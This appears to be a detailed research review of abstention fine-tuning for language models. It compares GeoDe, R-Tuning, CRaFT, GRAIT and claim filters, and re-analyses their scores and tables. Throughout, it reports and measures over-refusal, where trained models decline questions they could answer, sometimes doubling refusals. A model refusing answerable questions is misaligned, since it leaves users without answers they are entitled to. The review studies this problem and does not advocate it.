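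The result shows that changing the balance of answers and abstentions in the training set reduces either over-refusal or hallucination but increases the other. An and colleagues take this to imply that abstention fine-tuning can't eliminate both, but a better way of choosing or labelling examples could still reduce both. A more immediate problem is that a filter can appear to reduce over-refusal merely by leaving more answers in the training set. An and colleagues don't report the balance of their filtered sets, so we can't tell how much of the difference between GeoDe and Probe-Tuning comes from cleaner labels.

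The best balance also depends on the task. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a model that answers banking questions from retrieved documents and should abstain when they are insufficient. Its developers varied the share of refusal examples from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points and got the best trade-off at 22%. Beyond 26%, the model refused many questions it could have answered from the documents. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues used four refusals for every answer in their CRaFT experiments.

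### Selecting within each class

The simplest way to control the balance between "known" and "unknown" questions is to rank each group separately by distance from the probe's decision boundary and keep a chosen number of the farthest from each. GeoDe's algorithm has a single cut-off for both groups, but the paper's overview diagram labels the farthest known and farthest unknown questions separately, so An and colleagues may have done this in practice.

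In CRaFT, Zhu and colleagues also chose the two classes separately. They used the same 1:4 ratio for CRaFT and its main baseline, so a difference in balance can't explain CRaFT's advantage over that baseline. In *GRAIT*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) set a separate count for each class too. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept the known questions with the highest accuracy. For unknown questions, they chose those whose training gradients were closest in direction to the average gradient for learning to refuse.

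GRAIT also gives each refusal example a weight in the loss. The weight is larger if the example's gradient helps the model refuse unknown questions without pushing it to refuse known ones. The weights average to one, so they change the relative influence of each refusal example but not the total weight on refusals. This could limit over-refusal even when the balance between refusals and answers is fixed.

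Separate selection can make the labels noisier, because the cut-off for the smaller class has to move towards the hyperplane. In the example, keeping the original 55% share of answers for Qwen3-8B leaves about 10% of the labels in conflict with the grades, the same as before. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, keeping the original 66% share raises the conflicts from about 7% to 10% overall, and from 9% to 17% among the refusals. Keeping fewer questions from both classes would avoid some of this noise but make the training set smaller.

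The fairest baseline for any selection is a random set of the same size and balance. Newman and colleagues did something similar when filtering claims. Their probe deleted more claims than their external fact-checker did, and shorter texts tend to be more factual, so they matched the number of claims across filters and added a random filter as a control.

### What to log

A few records, most of them cheap, would make a filtered fine-tuning run much easier to interpret:

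- **The retained count.** Record the number of questions before and after filtering, and the probe's probability at each cut-off. A count of 58,200 where 19,400 should be would expose the percentile slip immediately.
- **The balance.** Record how many targets are answers and how many are refusals, both before and after filtering. If the filter shifts the balance, train a second model on a random set with the new balance.
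- **Agreement between the probe and the grades.** Grade one answer to each of 400 randomly chosen retained questions, if the rest have no grades. If 10% of the labels disagree, this sample measures the rate to within about three percentage points. Report the rate separately for answers and refusals, because a small class can have many errors without affecting the total much.
- **A sample of discarded questions.** Read perhaps 50 from close to the hyperplane and 50 from just short of the cut-off, with the model's answers and the reference answers beside them. Look for correct answers that the judge rejected, questions with several valid answers, and topics that the filter has removed almost entirely. If the questions just short of the cut-off mostly have sound labels, X is probably too small.

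Reading examples can also reveal a bias that isn't visible in the numbers. Newman and colleagues read about 100 claims on which their probe and fact-checker disagreed, and found that the claims only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed. Some of the claims the fact-checker rejected were true.

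## What happened when near-boundary examples were discarded

An and colleagues fine-tuned some models on questions far from the probe's hyperplane and others on randomly chosen questions. The first group scored about three points higher on a 100-point scale. How much this difference means depends on how they calculate the score and on what else changed along with the filter.

### The three scores

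The fine-tuned model can answer a known or unknown test question correctly, answer it wrongly or refuse it. An and colleagues' table has cells for five of the six combinations:

| Original model | Fine-tuned model correct | Fine-tuned model wrong | Fine-tuned model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (known) | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| Wrong (unknown) | no cell | N₄ | N₅ |

From these counts they compute one F1 score for answering and another for refusing. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. (The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which lies closer to the smaller of the two.) For answering, recall is the share of known questions that the model still answers correctly, and precision is the share of its answers that are correct. For refusing, recall is the share of unknown questions that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that fall on unknown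 questions. The formulas simplify to

answer score = 2N₁ / (2N₁ + 2N₂ + N₃ + N₄)

refusal score = 2N₅ / (2N₅ + N₃ + N₄).

The combined score is the harmonic mean of these two. An and colleagues call the three scores helpfulness, truthfulness and reliability.

Suppose a test has 550 known and 450 unknown questions. The fine-tuned model answers 430 of the known questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and refuses the other 100. It answers 100 of the unknown questions incorrectly and refuses the other 350. Recall and precision for answering are both 430/550, so the answer score is 78.2. Recall and precision for refusing are both 350/450, so the refusal score is 77.8. The combined score is 78.0.

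*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, by An and Xu, who also worked on GeoDe, introduced the combined score to replace an older "reliability score" that can rate made-up answers above refusals. On a test with only unanswerable questions, the older score gives 0 to a model that refuses them all and 0.25 to a model that makes up answers to half of them.

The new score doesn't count questions that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model gets right, which belong in the table's empty cell. Such cases can be common. An and Xu's own training method raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on ParaRel from 48.8% to 59.4%, so at least a tenth of the questions must have gone from wrong to right.

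The GeoDe paper doesn't explain how it scores these questions. In the example above, suppose 30 of the 100 "wrong" answers to unknown questions were right. Leaving them out would raise the combined score from 78.0 to 80.4, a change nearly as large as GeoDe's lead over R-Tuning on TriviaQA.

The test labels have the same weakness as the training labels, because each depends on a single greedy answer. Even when the original model could easily have answered a question either correctly or incorrectly, the score counts a refusal as right or wrong based on that one answer.

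### GeoDe against training without a filter

The table gives the combined scores for the two main models. An and colleagues trained every fine-tuned model on TriviaQA, so the other three datasets test transfer to new kinds of question. "Prompt only" is the original model with an instruction to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know.

| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
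|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama3-8B** | | | | |
| Prompt only | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Probe-Tuning, question token | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| GeoDe, question token | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Probe-Tuning, answer token | 73.4 | 56.9 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
| GeoDe, answer token | 76.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 | 31.2 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | |
| Prompt only | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
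| R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Probe-Tuning, question token | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| GeoDe, question token | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| Probe-Tuning, answer token | 74.1 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| GeoDe, answer token | 75.6 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 22.8 |

GeoDe beats R-Tuning in all 16 comparisons. It also beats Probe-Tuning in all 16 when both use the same token, by 0.3 to 8.1 points (2.7 on average). Probe-Tuning lacks the distance filter, so this second result is fairly consistent evidence for filtering. However, the 16 comparisons are not independent, because they share two models, one training collection and the same test questions.

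Replacing graded labels with the probe's labels made little difference by itself. Probe-Tuning scored higher than R-Tuning in seven comparisons, lower in eight and the same in one. If lucky guesses and badly formatted answers had made many of R-Tuning's labels wrong, and the probe had corrected them, Probe-Tuning should have done better.

The worked example roughly illustrates the size of the gains, since its scores are close to those of question-token GeoDe on TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B. R-Tuning's scores in the same setting would fit a model that answers 421 known questions correctly and 20 incorrectly and refuses 109. On unknown questions, that model would give 119 wrong answers and refuse 331. The model in the worked example gives nine more correct answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per thousand questions. These differences are only illustrative, because other counts would fit the same scores.

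On TriviaQA, the question-token version improved both the answer score and the refusal score over R-Tuning for both models. But on SciQ with Qwen3-8B, the answer score fell from 86.5 to 81.8 while the refusal score rose from 45.1 to 47.2. The combined score still rose by half a point because it is a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower score.

Some of these differences depend on few questions. Of SciQ's 1,000 test questions, 81.6% count as known for Qwen3-8B, which leaves 184 unknown. The measured refusal rate on these 184 has a standard error of up to 3.7 percentage points. On SimpleQA, the answer score depends heavily on about 240 known questions. TriviaQA has 11,313 test questions, so the gains there are much larger than the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

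An and colleagues also tried two smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but compared GeoDe only with R-Tuning.

| Model | Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | R-Tuning | 68.7 | 54.1 | 69.9 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GeoDe | 69.5 | 53.8 | 75.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | R-Tuning | 74.6 | 54.5 | 71.8 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | GeoDe | 76.9 | 60.2 | 72.1 | 19.5 |

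The paper describes GeoDe as better at both model sizes and on all four datasets, but the 1.7B model lost 0.3 points on Natural Questions. The combined score can also change little when refusal improves a lot. On SimpleQA, the same model's refusal score rose from 63.3 to 98.5, but its combined score rose by only 1.9 because its answer score was still under 7.

### Equal-sized tiers

In the comparisons so far, R-Tuning and Probe-Tuning use randomly chosen questions, but the paper doesn't report how many, so their training sets may have been larger or smaller than GeoDe's. An ablation, which changes one part of a method to see what it contributes, provides a cleaner test. An and colleagues ranked the training questions for Qwen3-8B by distance from the hyperplane and fine-tuned separate models on the farthest quarter, the middle quarter (from the 37.5th to the 62.5th percentile) and the nearest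 quarter. Each quarter has about 19,400 questions, with targets based on the probe's labels.

The second column below estimates how often the probe's label contradicts the graded answer, under the same assumptions as the earlier estimates for this model.

| Quarter | Labels contradicting the grade (estimate) | TriviaQA, question token | TriviaQA, answer token | Natural Questions, question token | Natural Questions, answer token |
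|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest | 10% | 77.6 | 75.6 | 61.6 | 60.0 |
| Middle | 27% | 74.6 | 74.1 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| Nearest | 44% | 73.2 | 70.5 | 58.0 | 56.6 |

The combined score falls from the farthest quarter to the nearest in every column. This is the best evidence in the paper that distance from the hyperplane predicts how useful a training example is, because the amount of data is the same throughout. (The individual scores are slightly less tidy. With the question token, the nearest quarter has a higher answer score on TriviaQA than the middle one, 75.2 against 74.9.)

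What surprises me less than it might is the direction; the size is the striking part.

Almost half of the labels in the quarter of examples nearest the boundary probably conflicted with the grades. Yet training on them lowered the TriviaQA score by only 4.4 points, and the resulting model still scored ten points higher than the original model with prompting. It also did about as well as question-token Probe-Tuning (73.3), which used random questions that should have had much more accurate labels. Much of what a model learns from abstention fine-tuning, such as a general readiness to refuse, apparently doesn't require accurate labels.

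The quarters differ in more than label noise. Under the same assumptions, answers would make up about 66% of targets in the farthest quarter, 57% in the middle and 52% in the nearest. An and colleagues don't report these shares, although their class-balance experiment showed that the share affects how often a model refuses. The farthest questions may also cover different topics, or be a mix of unusually easy and unusually hard ones.

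A more basic limitation is that the probe supplied the labels in all three quarters. The nearest questions might be poor training examples, or the probe might just have labeled them badly. Repeating the experiment with graded answers as labels would distinguish these explanations. If training on the nearest quarter then worked as well as training on the farthest, grading near-boundary questions would be better than discarding them.

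### Changing how much to keep

An and colleagues also varied the retained fraction X for question-token GeoDe on Qwen3-8B. The question counts in the table are calculated from the 77,622 questions available.

| X | Questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 4,900 | 68.1 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 19.1 |
| 12.5% | 9,700 | 73.4 | 57.4 | 61.9 | 20.4 |
| 25% | 19,400 | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
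| 50% | 38,800 | 75.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 20.9 |
| 75% | 58,200 | 75.4 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 20.6 |

Three datasets peak at 25%, while SciQ peaks at 12.5%. An and colleagues attribute this to a balance between too little data and too much noise. That is plausible, but the sweep changes the amount of data and the noise together. The number of weight updates also grows, from about 900 at the smallest setting to 10,900 at the largest.

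The amount of data clearly matters once filtering discards more examples than the best-scoring cut-off does. The 6.25% of questions farthest from the boundary, about 4,900, should have the cleanest labels. But the model trained on them scored 68.1 on TriviaQA, five points below the model trained on the nearest 25%, about 19,400 questions with very bad labels. The smaller set probably also had a larger share of answers, which may have contributed to its lower score.

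The case that label noise lowers the score is stronger when more than 25% of the examples are kept, because more data would normally help. Keeping 75% instead of 25% triples the data and, by the same estimate as before, roughly doubles the share of labels that contradict the grade, from 10% to 21%. The TriviaQA score drops by 2.2 points. Training on 19,400 questions drawn at random from the 75% farthest from the boundary would show how much of that drop comes from the questions themselves and how much from the longer training.

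The sweep reports scores on the same test questions as the main results. If An and colleagues chose 25% as the best of the five settings because of these scores, the main results for Qwen3-8B are somewhat inflated. At 50% and 75%, GeoDe's lead over R-Tuning on TriviaQA shrinks to 0.6 and 0.4 points, and at the two smallest settings R-Tuning scores higher.

### A filter without hidden states

R-Tuning-01, the rule that keeps only questions with unanimous results, scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions with Qwen3-8B. An and colleagues describe it as inferior to GeoDe. GeoDe's question-token version did score higher (77.6 and 61.6), but its answer-token version scored lower on TriviaQA (75.6) and the same on Natural Questions.

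The unanimity rule scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary R-Tuning on TriviaQA and 1.3 points higher on Natural Questions. The TriviaQA gain is nearly half that of question-token GeoDe. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from removing ambiguous questions by any sensible method, with or without a probe.

R-Tuning-01 discards unstable questions but keeps unseparated ones, so its gain over R-Tuning suggests that unstable questions do some harm, or at least take the place of better examples. GeoDe's further gain might come from also discarding unseparated questions. It might equally come from differences in the number of examples or the balance of targets, which the paper doesn't report for R-Tuning-01.

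GeoDe's clearer advantage is that it needs far fewer graded answers than the unanimity rule. A fair test would allow both methods the same number of graded answers, which would give R-Tuning-01 a much smaller pool to choose from.

### Missing and doubtful numbers

An and colleagues don't report how much the results differ between their three random seeds. The 1.4-point gap between GeoDe and R-Tuning-01 is meaningful if repeated runs typically vary by 0.3 points, but it could easily be luck if they vary by 1.5. The large gaps, such as the five points between the farthest and nearest quarters with the answer token, are less likely to be luck.

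In the tier experiment, the answer-token row for the middle quarter looks like a copying mistake. All six scores are identical to those for Probe-Tuning: 75.4, 72.8 and 74.1 on TriviaQA, and 50.1, 69.2 and 58.1 on Natural Questions. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to match to a tenth of a point on all six. Until someone checks the original results, it is safer to ignore that row and compare only the farthest and nearest quarters for the answer token.

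The "Uncertainty" baseline in the GeoDe paper, which prompts a model to answer and then state whether it is sure, has a similar problem. Its nine Llama scores on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ are the same as those in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, which graded answers by string matching, but the GeoDe paper reports using a model as the judge. These scores are probably not comparable with the rest, though the baseline was a weak competitor and the main conclusions don't depend on it.

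An and colleagues don't break down their results by each test question's distance from the hyperplane, which would be the most useful addition. They expect the filter to sharpen the boundary between answering and refusing, but it also removes all training examples near that boundary. A model could improve on easy cases, get worse on ambiguous ones and still earn a higher combined score.

It would be easy to check whether filtering sharpened the boundary. One could use the original probe to sort the test questions into ten groups by distance from the boundary, then measure the rates of over-refusal and wrong answers in each group. Better results in the nearest groups would support the claim of a sharper boundary. If only the distant groups improved, filtering would just be making the model more reliable on clear cases.

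### Questions with retrieved passages

An and colleagues also tested the models on questions with accompanying passages, from RAG-Bench. In one condition, the passage contains the correct answer, and in the other, it is followed by a second passage that is relevant to the question but doesn't contain the answer. A question counts as unknown if the original model gets it wrong even when given the passage with the answer, so the test concerns reading mistakes more than missing knowledge. The table gives percentages of all questions, plus the combined score. An and colleagues don't name the model they used.

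| Method | Correct | Wrong | Combined | Correct, with distractor | Wrong, with distractor | Combined, with distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.2 | 28.8 | – | 63.8 | 36.2 | – |
| R-Tuning | 61.0 | 11.8 | 63.7 | 50.4 | 15.3 | 62.1 |
| Probe-Tuning, question token | 67.3 | 13.0 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 16.8 | 60.8 |
| GeoDe, question token | 51.5 | 9.2 | 61.8 | 49.1 | 11.4 | 64.5 |
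| Probe-Tuning, answer token | 54.8 | 11.9 | 63.2 | 50.0 | 15.7 | 63.5 |
| GeoDe, answer token | 55.8 | 9.2 | 69.3 | 53.4 | 13.0 | 65.7 |

With the answer token, GeoDe gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than Probe-Tuning in both conditions, which is an improvement regardless of how one values refusals.

Without the distractor, the question-token version cut wrong answers from Probe-Tuning's 13.0% to 9.2%, but correct answers fell from 67.3% to 51.5%. It lost about four correct answers for every wrong one it avoided. If a correct answer earns one point and a refusal earns zero, this trade raises the total score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 4.2 points. With the distractor, the threshold is 2.6 points.

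GeoDe's question-token model refused 39.3% of all questions, about twice Probe-Tuning's 19.7%, but it was not much better at choosing which ones to answer. Of the questions it did answer, it got 84.8% right, compared with 83.8% for Probe-Tuning.

Even so, GeoDe's combined score was slightly higher than Probe-Tuning's, 61.8 against 61.0. This is partly because the score gives no credit for correct answers to questions that the original model got wrong (the empty cell in the scoring table). If Probe-Tuning's correct answers had all been to known questions, its answer score would have been 2 × 67.3 / (71.2 + 80.3), or 88.8, where 71.2 is the percentage of known questions and 80.3 is the percentage the model answered. The paper reports 83.8, so some of the correct answers must have been to questions that the original model got wrong.

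Calculated from the published figures, these answers make up about 4% of all questions if An and colleagues counted them as wrong and 7% if they excluded them. The same calculation puts over-refusal at about 30% of known questions for GeoDe's question-token version and 11 to 14% for Probe-Tuning, so in this test the filter more than doubled over-refusal, which it was meant to reduce.

Other kinds of abstention training make a similar trade-off. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that can use both retrieved documents and their own knowledge, tested two models trained with Trust-Align, a method that teaches models to answer only from the documents. This training raised the share of unanswerable questions that the 3-billion-parameter model correctly refused from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, while every configuration outside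 Trust-Align attempted at least 78.7%. The 7-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. *DeclineCraft* concludes that this training moves a model along the trade-off between answering and refusing without improving the trade-off. GeoDe's question-token results fit that description, but its answer-token results are somewhat better.

### Two failures with a distractor

An and colleagues examine two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B, with the probe's output after each piece of text.

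| Question | Question alone | With the passage containing the answer | With the distractor added | Model's answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Latin language originate from? | 0.605 | 0.456 | 0.721 | River Tiber | Italic languages |
| Who was Anakin Skywalker? | 0.983 | 0.946 | 0.591 | Jake Lloyd | Darth Vader |

In the second, clearer case, the distractor mentions Jake Lloyd, who played the young Anakin, and the model gave his name. The probe's output fell sharply but stayed above one half. Training on clear-cut questions may not prepare a model for cases like this, where new text makes a well-known answer uncertain.

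In the Latin case, the model's answer, "River Tiber", appears in the passage that contains the reference answer, although An and colleagues say the model took it from the distractor. The passage says that Latin came from the region around the river. The question asks where Latin originated, so a place is arguably a better answer than a language family. The supposed hallucination may therefore be a grading error, in which case the probe's rise to 0.721 was in the right direction.

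Neither case shows the probe making the decision, because the fine-tuned model answers or refuses without it.

### Unanswerable questions

The last test uses questions that nobody should answer directly. Alcuna's questions are about invented entities, FalseQA's contradict common sense, and Self-Aware's have no definite answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model refused to answer.

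| Method | Llama3-8B: Alcuna | FalseQA | Self-Aware | Qwen3-8B: Alcuna | FalseQA | Self-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 98.3 | 91.8 | 98.1 | 78.2 | 67.5 | 82.6 |
| Probe-Tuning, question token | 99.2 | 91.8 | 99.7 | 84.0 | 72.2 | 84.1 |
| GeoDe, question token | 98.2 | 92.4 | 99.2 | 94.5 | 67.6 | 88.3 |
| Probe-Tuning, answer token | 99.7 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 69.7 | 65.2 | 80.6 |
| GeoDe, answer token | 99.0 | 90.6 | 98.7 | 94.3 | 70.5 | 86.9 |

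For Qwen3-8B, GeoDe refused more often than Probe-Tuning in five of six comparisons, including by 10.5 and 24.6 points on Alcuna. For Llama3-8B, GeoDe refused less often in five of six. Those differences were mostly a point or less because nearly every method already refused almost everything.

These percentages are weak evidence of good judgment, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. *Twin Worlds* (2026), which studies abstention when a model reasons from supplied evidence, also notes that a model that abstains more is more conservative but not necessarily more reliable. Qwen3-8B's gains could reflect better recognition of unfamiliar names or just a greater tendency to refuse. Telling these apart would require a matching set of answerable questions for each of the three collections, such as questions about obscure but real entities to go with Alcuna's invented ones.

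"I don't know" isn't always the best response. A model asked who was the first man to walk on Mars should point out that nobody has. An and colleagues count a fine-tuned model's response as an abstention if it contains "I don't know", so a model that corrected the false premise in its own words could lose credit for a more helpful reply.

### Replications

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of GeoDe and no later paper that uses it as a baseline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026) compares its method with R-Tuning and two reinforcement learning methods, TruthRL and UCPO. TruthRL rewards a correct answer with 1 point, penalises a wrong one by 1 point and gives abstention a separate reward. The person training the model sets that reward and so explicitly controls the trade-off between wrong answers and refusals,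 which GeoDe's filter may shift by accident.

*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* comes closer in design. It compares refusal targets based on the model's confidence with targets based on correctness, using the same fine-tuning recipe for both. It keeps every question, so it doesn't test discarding, but the same design would suit GeoDe. One could hold the number of examples, the balance of targets and the training settings fixed, and vary only which questions are used and where their labels come from.

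An and colleagues released their code and ran their experiments on four graphics cards, so a small research group could replicate them. Just reporting each seed separately and rerunning the duplicated row would settle some of the doubts about the existing results.

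## What other filtering experiments say for and against discarding

Several research groups have tried to improve fine-tuning by selecting examples using criteria other than distance from a probe's hyperplane. Most found that selection raised their scores, but some of the improvement came from models refusing more often. Ambiguous questions can also be among the most useful training examples when the targets are always correct answers.

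### CRaFT: certainty and change during training

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to reduce static conflict, in which similar questions have opposite targets, and to avoid labels that go out of date during training. They estimate how often the model answers each question correctly. They then fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers reliably, and test the copy on all the questions. If the copy does better than the original model on an unknown question, they discard that question, because the model would probably learn to answer it during training.

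Next, they rank the remaining questions by certainty. For trivia, certainty is the average similarity among ten sampled answers. For multiple-choice questions, it is the negative entropy of the four options' probabilities. (The printed formula gives the entropy itself, which would reverse the ranking.) They keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest.

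Unlike a distance filter, this filter discards those questions labeled unknown to which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and keeps those where its answers vary. If the threshold for "known" is one half, a question the model answers correctly four times out of ten can stay in the training set with "I don't know" as its target.

The printed algorithm also discards unknown questions on which the copy did exactly as well as the original. A model that never answers a question correctly can't get worse at it, so this rule would remove the clearest unknown questions from TriviaQA. A figure caption in the paper describes excluding only the questions on which the copy did better, which makes more sense.

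### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues measure success with a score that compares the fine-tuned model with the original. They define it geometrically, but it simplifies to

score = c₂ − w₂ · (c₁ / w₁),

where c₁ and w₁ are the original model's percentages of correct and wrong answers, and c₂ and w₂ are the fine-tuned model's.

Suppose the original model answers 60% of questions correctly and 40% wrongly. After fine-tuning, it answers 50% correctly, answers 20% wrongly, and refuses the rest. Its score is 50 − 20 × 1.5 = 20. The original model scores 0, and so would a version that refused half of the questions at random. Refusing all the wrong answers and none of the correct ones would score 60.

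Unlike GeoDe's combined score, this score gives credit for questions that go from wrong to right. Its weakness is that the original model's accuracy determines the penalty for a wrong answer. For LLaMA3-8B, the penalty is 2.0 points on MMLU but only 0.7 on Natural Questions, and neither figure reflects how much a wrong answer would harm a user.

### CRaFT's results

The table shows LLaMA3-8B results as percentages, with the score in the last column for each dataset. The unfiltered baseline assigns targets by correctness, as R-Tuning does, and has the same amount of data and balance of targets as CRaFT.

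| Training examples | MMLU: correct | wrong | refused | score | TriviaQA: correct | wrong | refused | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, refusal prompt | 50.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 15.6 | 53.9 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 12.0 |
| Unfiltered baseline | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 20.4 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 18.8 |
| Certainty filter only | 57.5 | 15.3 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 49.1 | 18.0 | 32.9 | 12.8 |
| Change filter only | 62.1 | 18.4 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 43.0 | 11.2 | 45.8 | 20.5 |
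| CRaFT (both) | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 34.0 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 21.5 |

On MMLU, CRaFT raised the score from 20.4 to 34.0, and the certainty filter alone accounted for about half of the gain. But CRaFT was meant to reduce over-refusal, and it more than doubled the share of questions the model refused. The share of correct answers fell by 10.6 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 12.0. If a correct answer earns one point and a refusal earns zero, the change is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.9 points.

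Zhu and colleagues tested CRaFT with two models on four datasets each. It scored higher than the baseline in all eight cases but gave fewer correct answers in seven.

The certainty filter lowered LLaMA3-8B's score from 18.8 to 12.8 on TriviaQA and from −0.1 to −5.8 on Natural Questions, although the paper's summary reports gains on both multiple-choice and open questions. On both datasets, the filtered model refused less and answered wrongly more often, possibly because the filter discards unknown questions that the model consistently answers wrongly, so the model isn't trained to refuse them. For the older LLaMA2-7B, the filter raised scores by 1.4 points on TriviaQA and 0.5 on Natural Questions.

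The benefit of the change filter is also less certain than the main table suggests. Zhu and colleagues tried four sizes for the preliminary training set on MMLU, and the full method scored 27.7, 28.4, 34.0 and 31.2. All four scores beat the unfiltered baseline, but the lower two are barely above the 27.2 from filtering by certainty alone. The test has 1,540 questions, so the standard error on a score of 34.0 is about 2.3 points.

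### GRAIT: selection by gradients

GRAIT, the later method from Zhu and colleagues, selects and weights unknown questions by their gradients and keeps the known questions that the model answers most accurately. The table shows the same kind of score for LLaMA3-8B and includes an additional test, ARC-Challenge, which is a set of school science questions.

| Method | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
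|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, refusal prompt | 15.7 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| R-Tuning | 20.4 | 12.2 | −0.5 | −25.6 |
| CRaFT | 34.0 | 21.4 | 2.0 | −12.0 |
| GRAIT without weights | 35.5 | 33.6 | 17.4 | −4.8 |
| GRAIT | 36.4 | 34.3 | 18.5 | −4.4 |

GRAIT beats the other trained models in every column. But its score on Natural Questions is negative, which means its ratio of correct to wrong answers was worse than the original model's. A simple instruction to say "I don't know" did better there than any of the training methods.

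CRaFT scores 2.0 on TriviaQA in this table, compared with 21.5 in its own paper. The earlier experiment updated all of the model's weights (full fine-tuning), while this one used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The unfiltered baseline fell by a similar amount, from 18.8 to −0.5. The training method therefore changed scores by about 19 points, while CRaFT's filter changed them by less than three. GRAIT's 18.5 is no better than the unfiltered baseline's score with full fine-tuning.

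Zhu and colleagues also varied how they chose known questions while keeping GRAIT's selection of unknown ones. This is a fairly direct test of discarding ambiguous examples, because the known questions the model answers least accurately are the closest to being labelled unknown.

| Known questions used for training | Correct (MMLU) | Wrong | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 50.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 | 36.4 |
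| Random | 61.4 | 20.5 | 18.1 | 20.0 |
| Least accurate | 64.0 | 25.3 | 10.7 | 12.9 |

GRAIT's advantage over R-Tuning on MMLU depends on using clearly known questions. With random known questions, it scores about the same as R-Tuning's 20.4, even though it still uses gradients to choose the unknown questions.

The result supports discarding ambiguous examples because the model trained on ambiguous known questions gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as the model trained on clear ones. The model trained on ambiguous questions also answered the most questions correctly and refused the least, whereas Zhu and colleagues, in describing static conflict, expected conflicting examples to cause over-refusal.

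The extra refusals from training on clear examples weren't random. Correct answers fell by 13.6 points and wrong answers by 18.4, so more than half of the additional refusals replaced wrong answers. But a model with any reasonably informative measure of confidence would show a similar pattern if it only became more cautious. Comparing the models at the same refusal rate would show whether selection improved the model's judgment.

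### Filtering claims in long texts

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tests a different filter, which uses a probe to predict whether a single claim is true. The filter deletes claims the probe classifies as false, regardless of their distance from the decision boundary.

In the biography experiment, Newman and colleagues had Mistral 7B write ten biographies of each of 7,207 people and fine-tuned it on the claims that passed the filter. An external fact-checking model, which compared claims with Wikipedia, provided the probe's training labels, served as an alternative filter and graded the final biographies.

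To control for length, Newman and colleagues cut every version of a training text to the number of claims that the strictest filter left. They shortened the probe's version by keeping the claims with the highest predicted probability of being true, so the length control introduced some selection by distance, but only on the "true" side.

| Filter on the model's own text | Claims supported | Claims per biography | Refused |
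|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| External fact-checker | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

About half of the total improvement came with the random filter, which made the biographies shorter and taught the model to refuse some requests. Filtering with the probe added another 23.2 points. The probe's lead over the fact-checker is surprising because the fact-checker also graded the results, which should have favoured its own selection. The standard deviations across three random seeds were below one point for all three filters.

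The more accurate biographies contained much less information. Before fine-tuning, a typical biography had about 19 supported claims and 44 unsupported ones. After fine-tuning with the probe filter, it had about eight supported claims and two or three unsupported ones.

The probe had the highest accuracy for all three models and all three kinds of text, although its lead over the fact-checker ranged from 0.1 to 7.9 points. Ranking by distance would not have stopped the Llama-2-7B-Chat probe from rejecting every claim in the Wikipedia biographies. If a probe put every question on the "unknown" side, GeoDe's filter would still return a quarter of the questions, all with "I don't know" as the target.

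In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) also filtered claims, but tested directly whether the model knew each one. They took responses to 3,468 everyday prompts and asked Qwen3-4B's base model five questions about each factual claim, sampling two answers per question. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. Another model then rewrote the responses without the unknown claims.

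In their most controlled experiment, Becker and colleagues varied the share of factual claims in the training responses that were known, while keeping the prompts, the 1,777 answers and the 302 refusals the same. The table shows the results when the fine-tuned models described 500 people.

| Known claims in training | Claims supported | Supported claims in total | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
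| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

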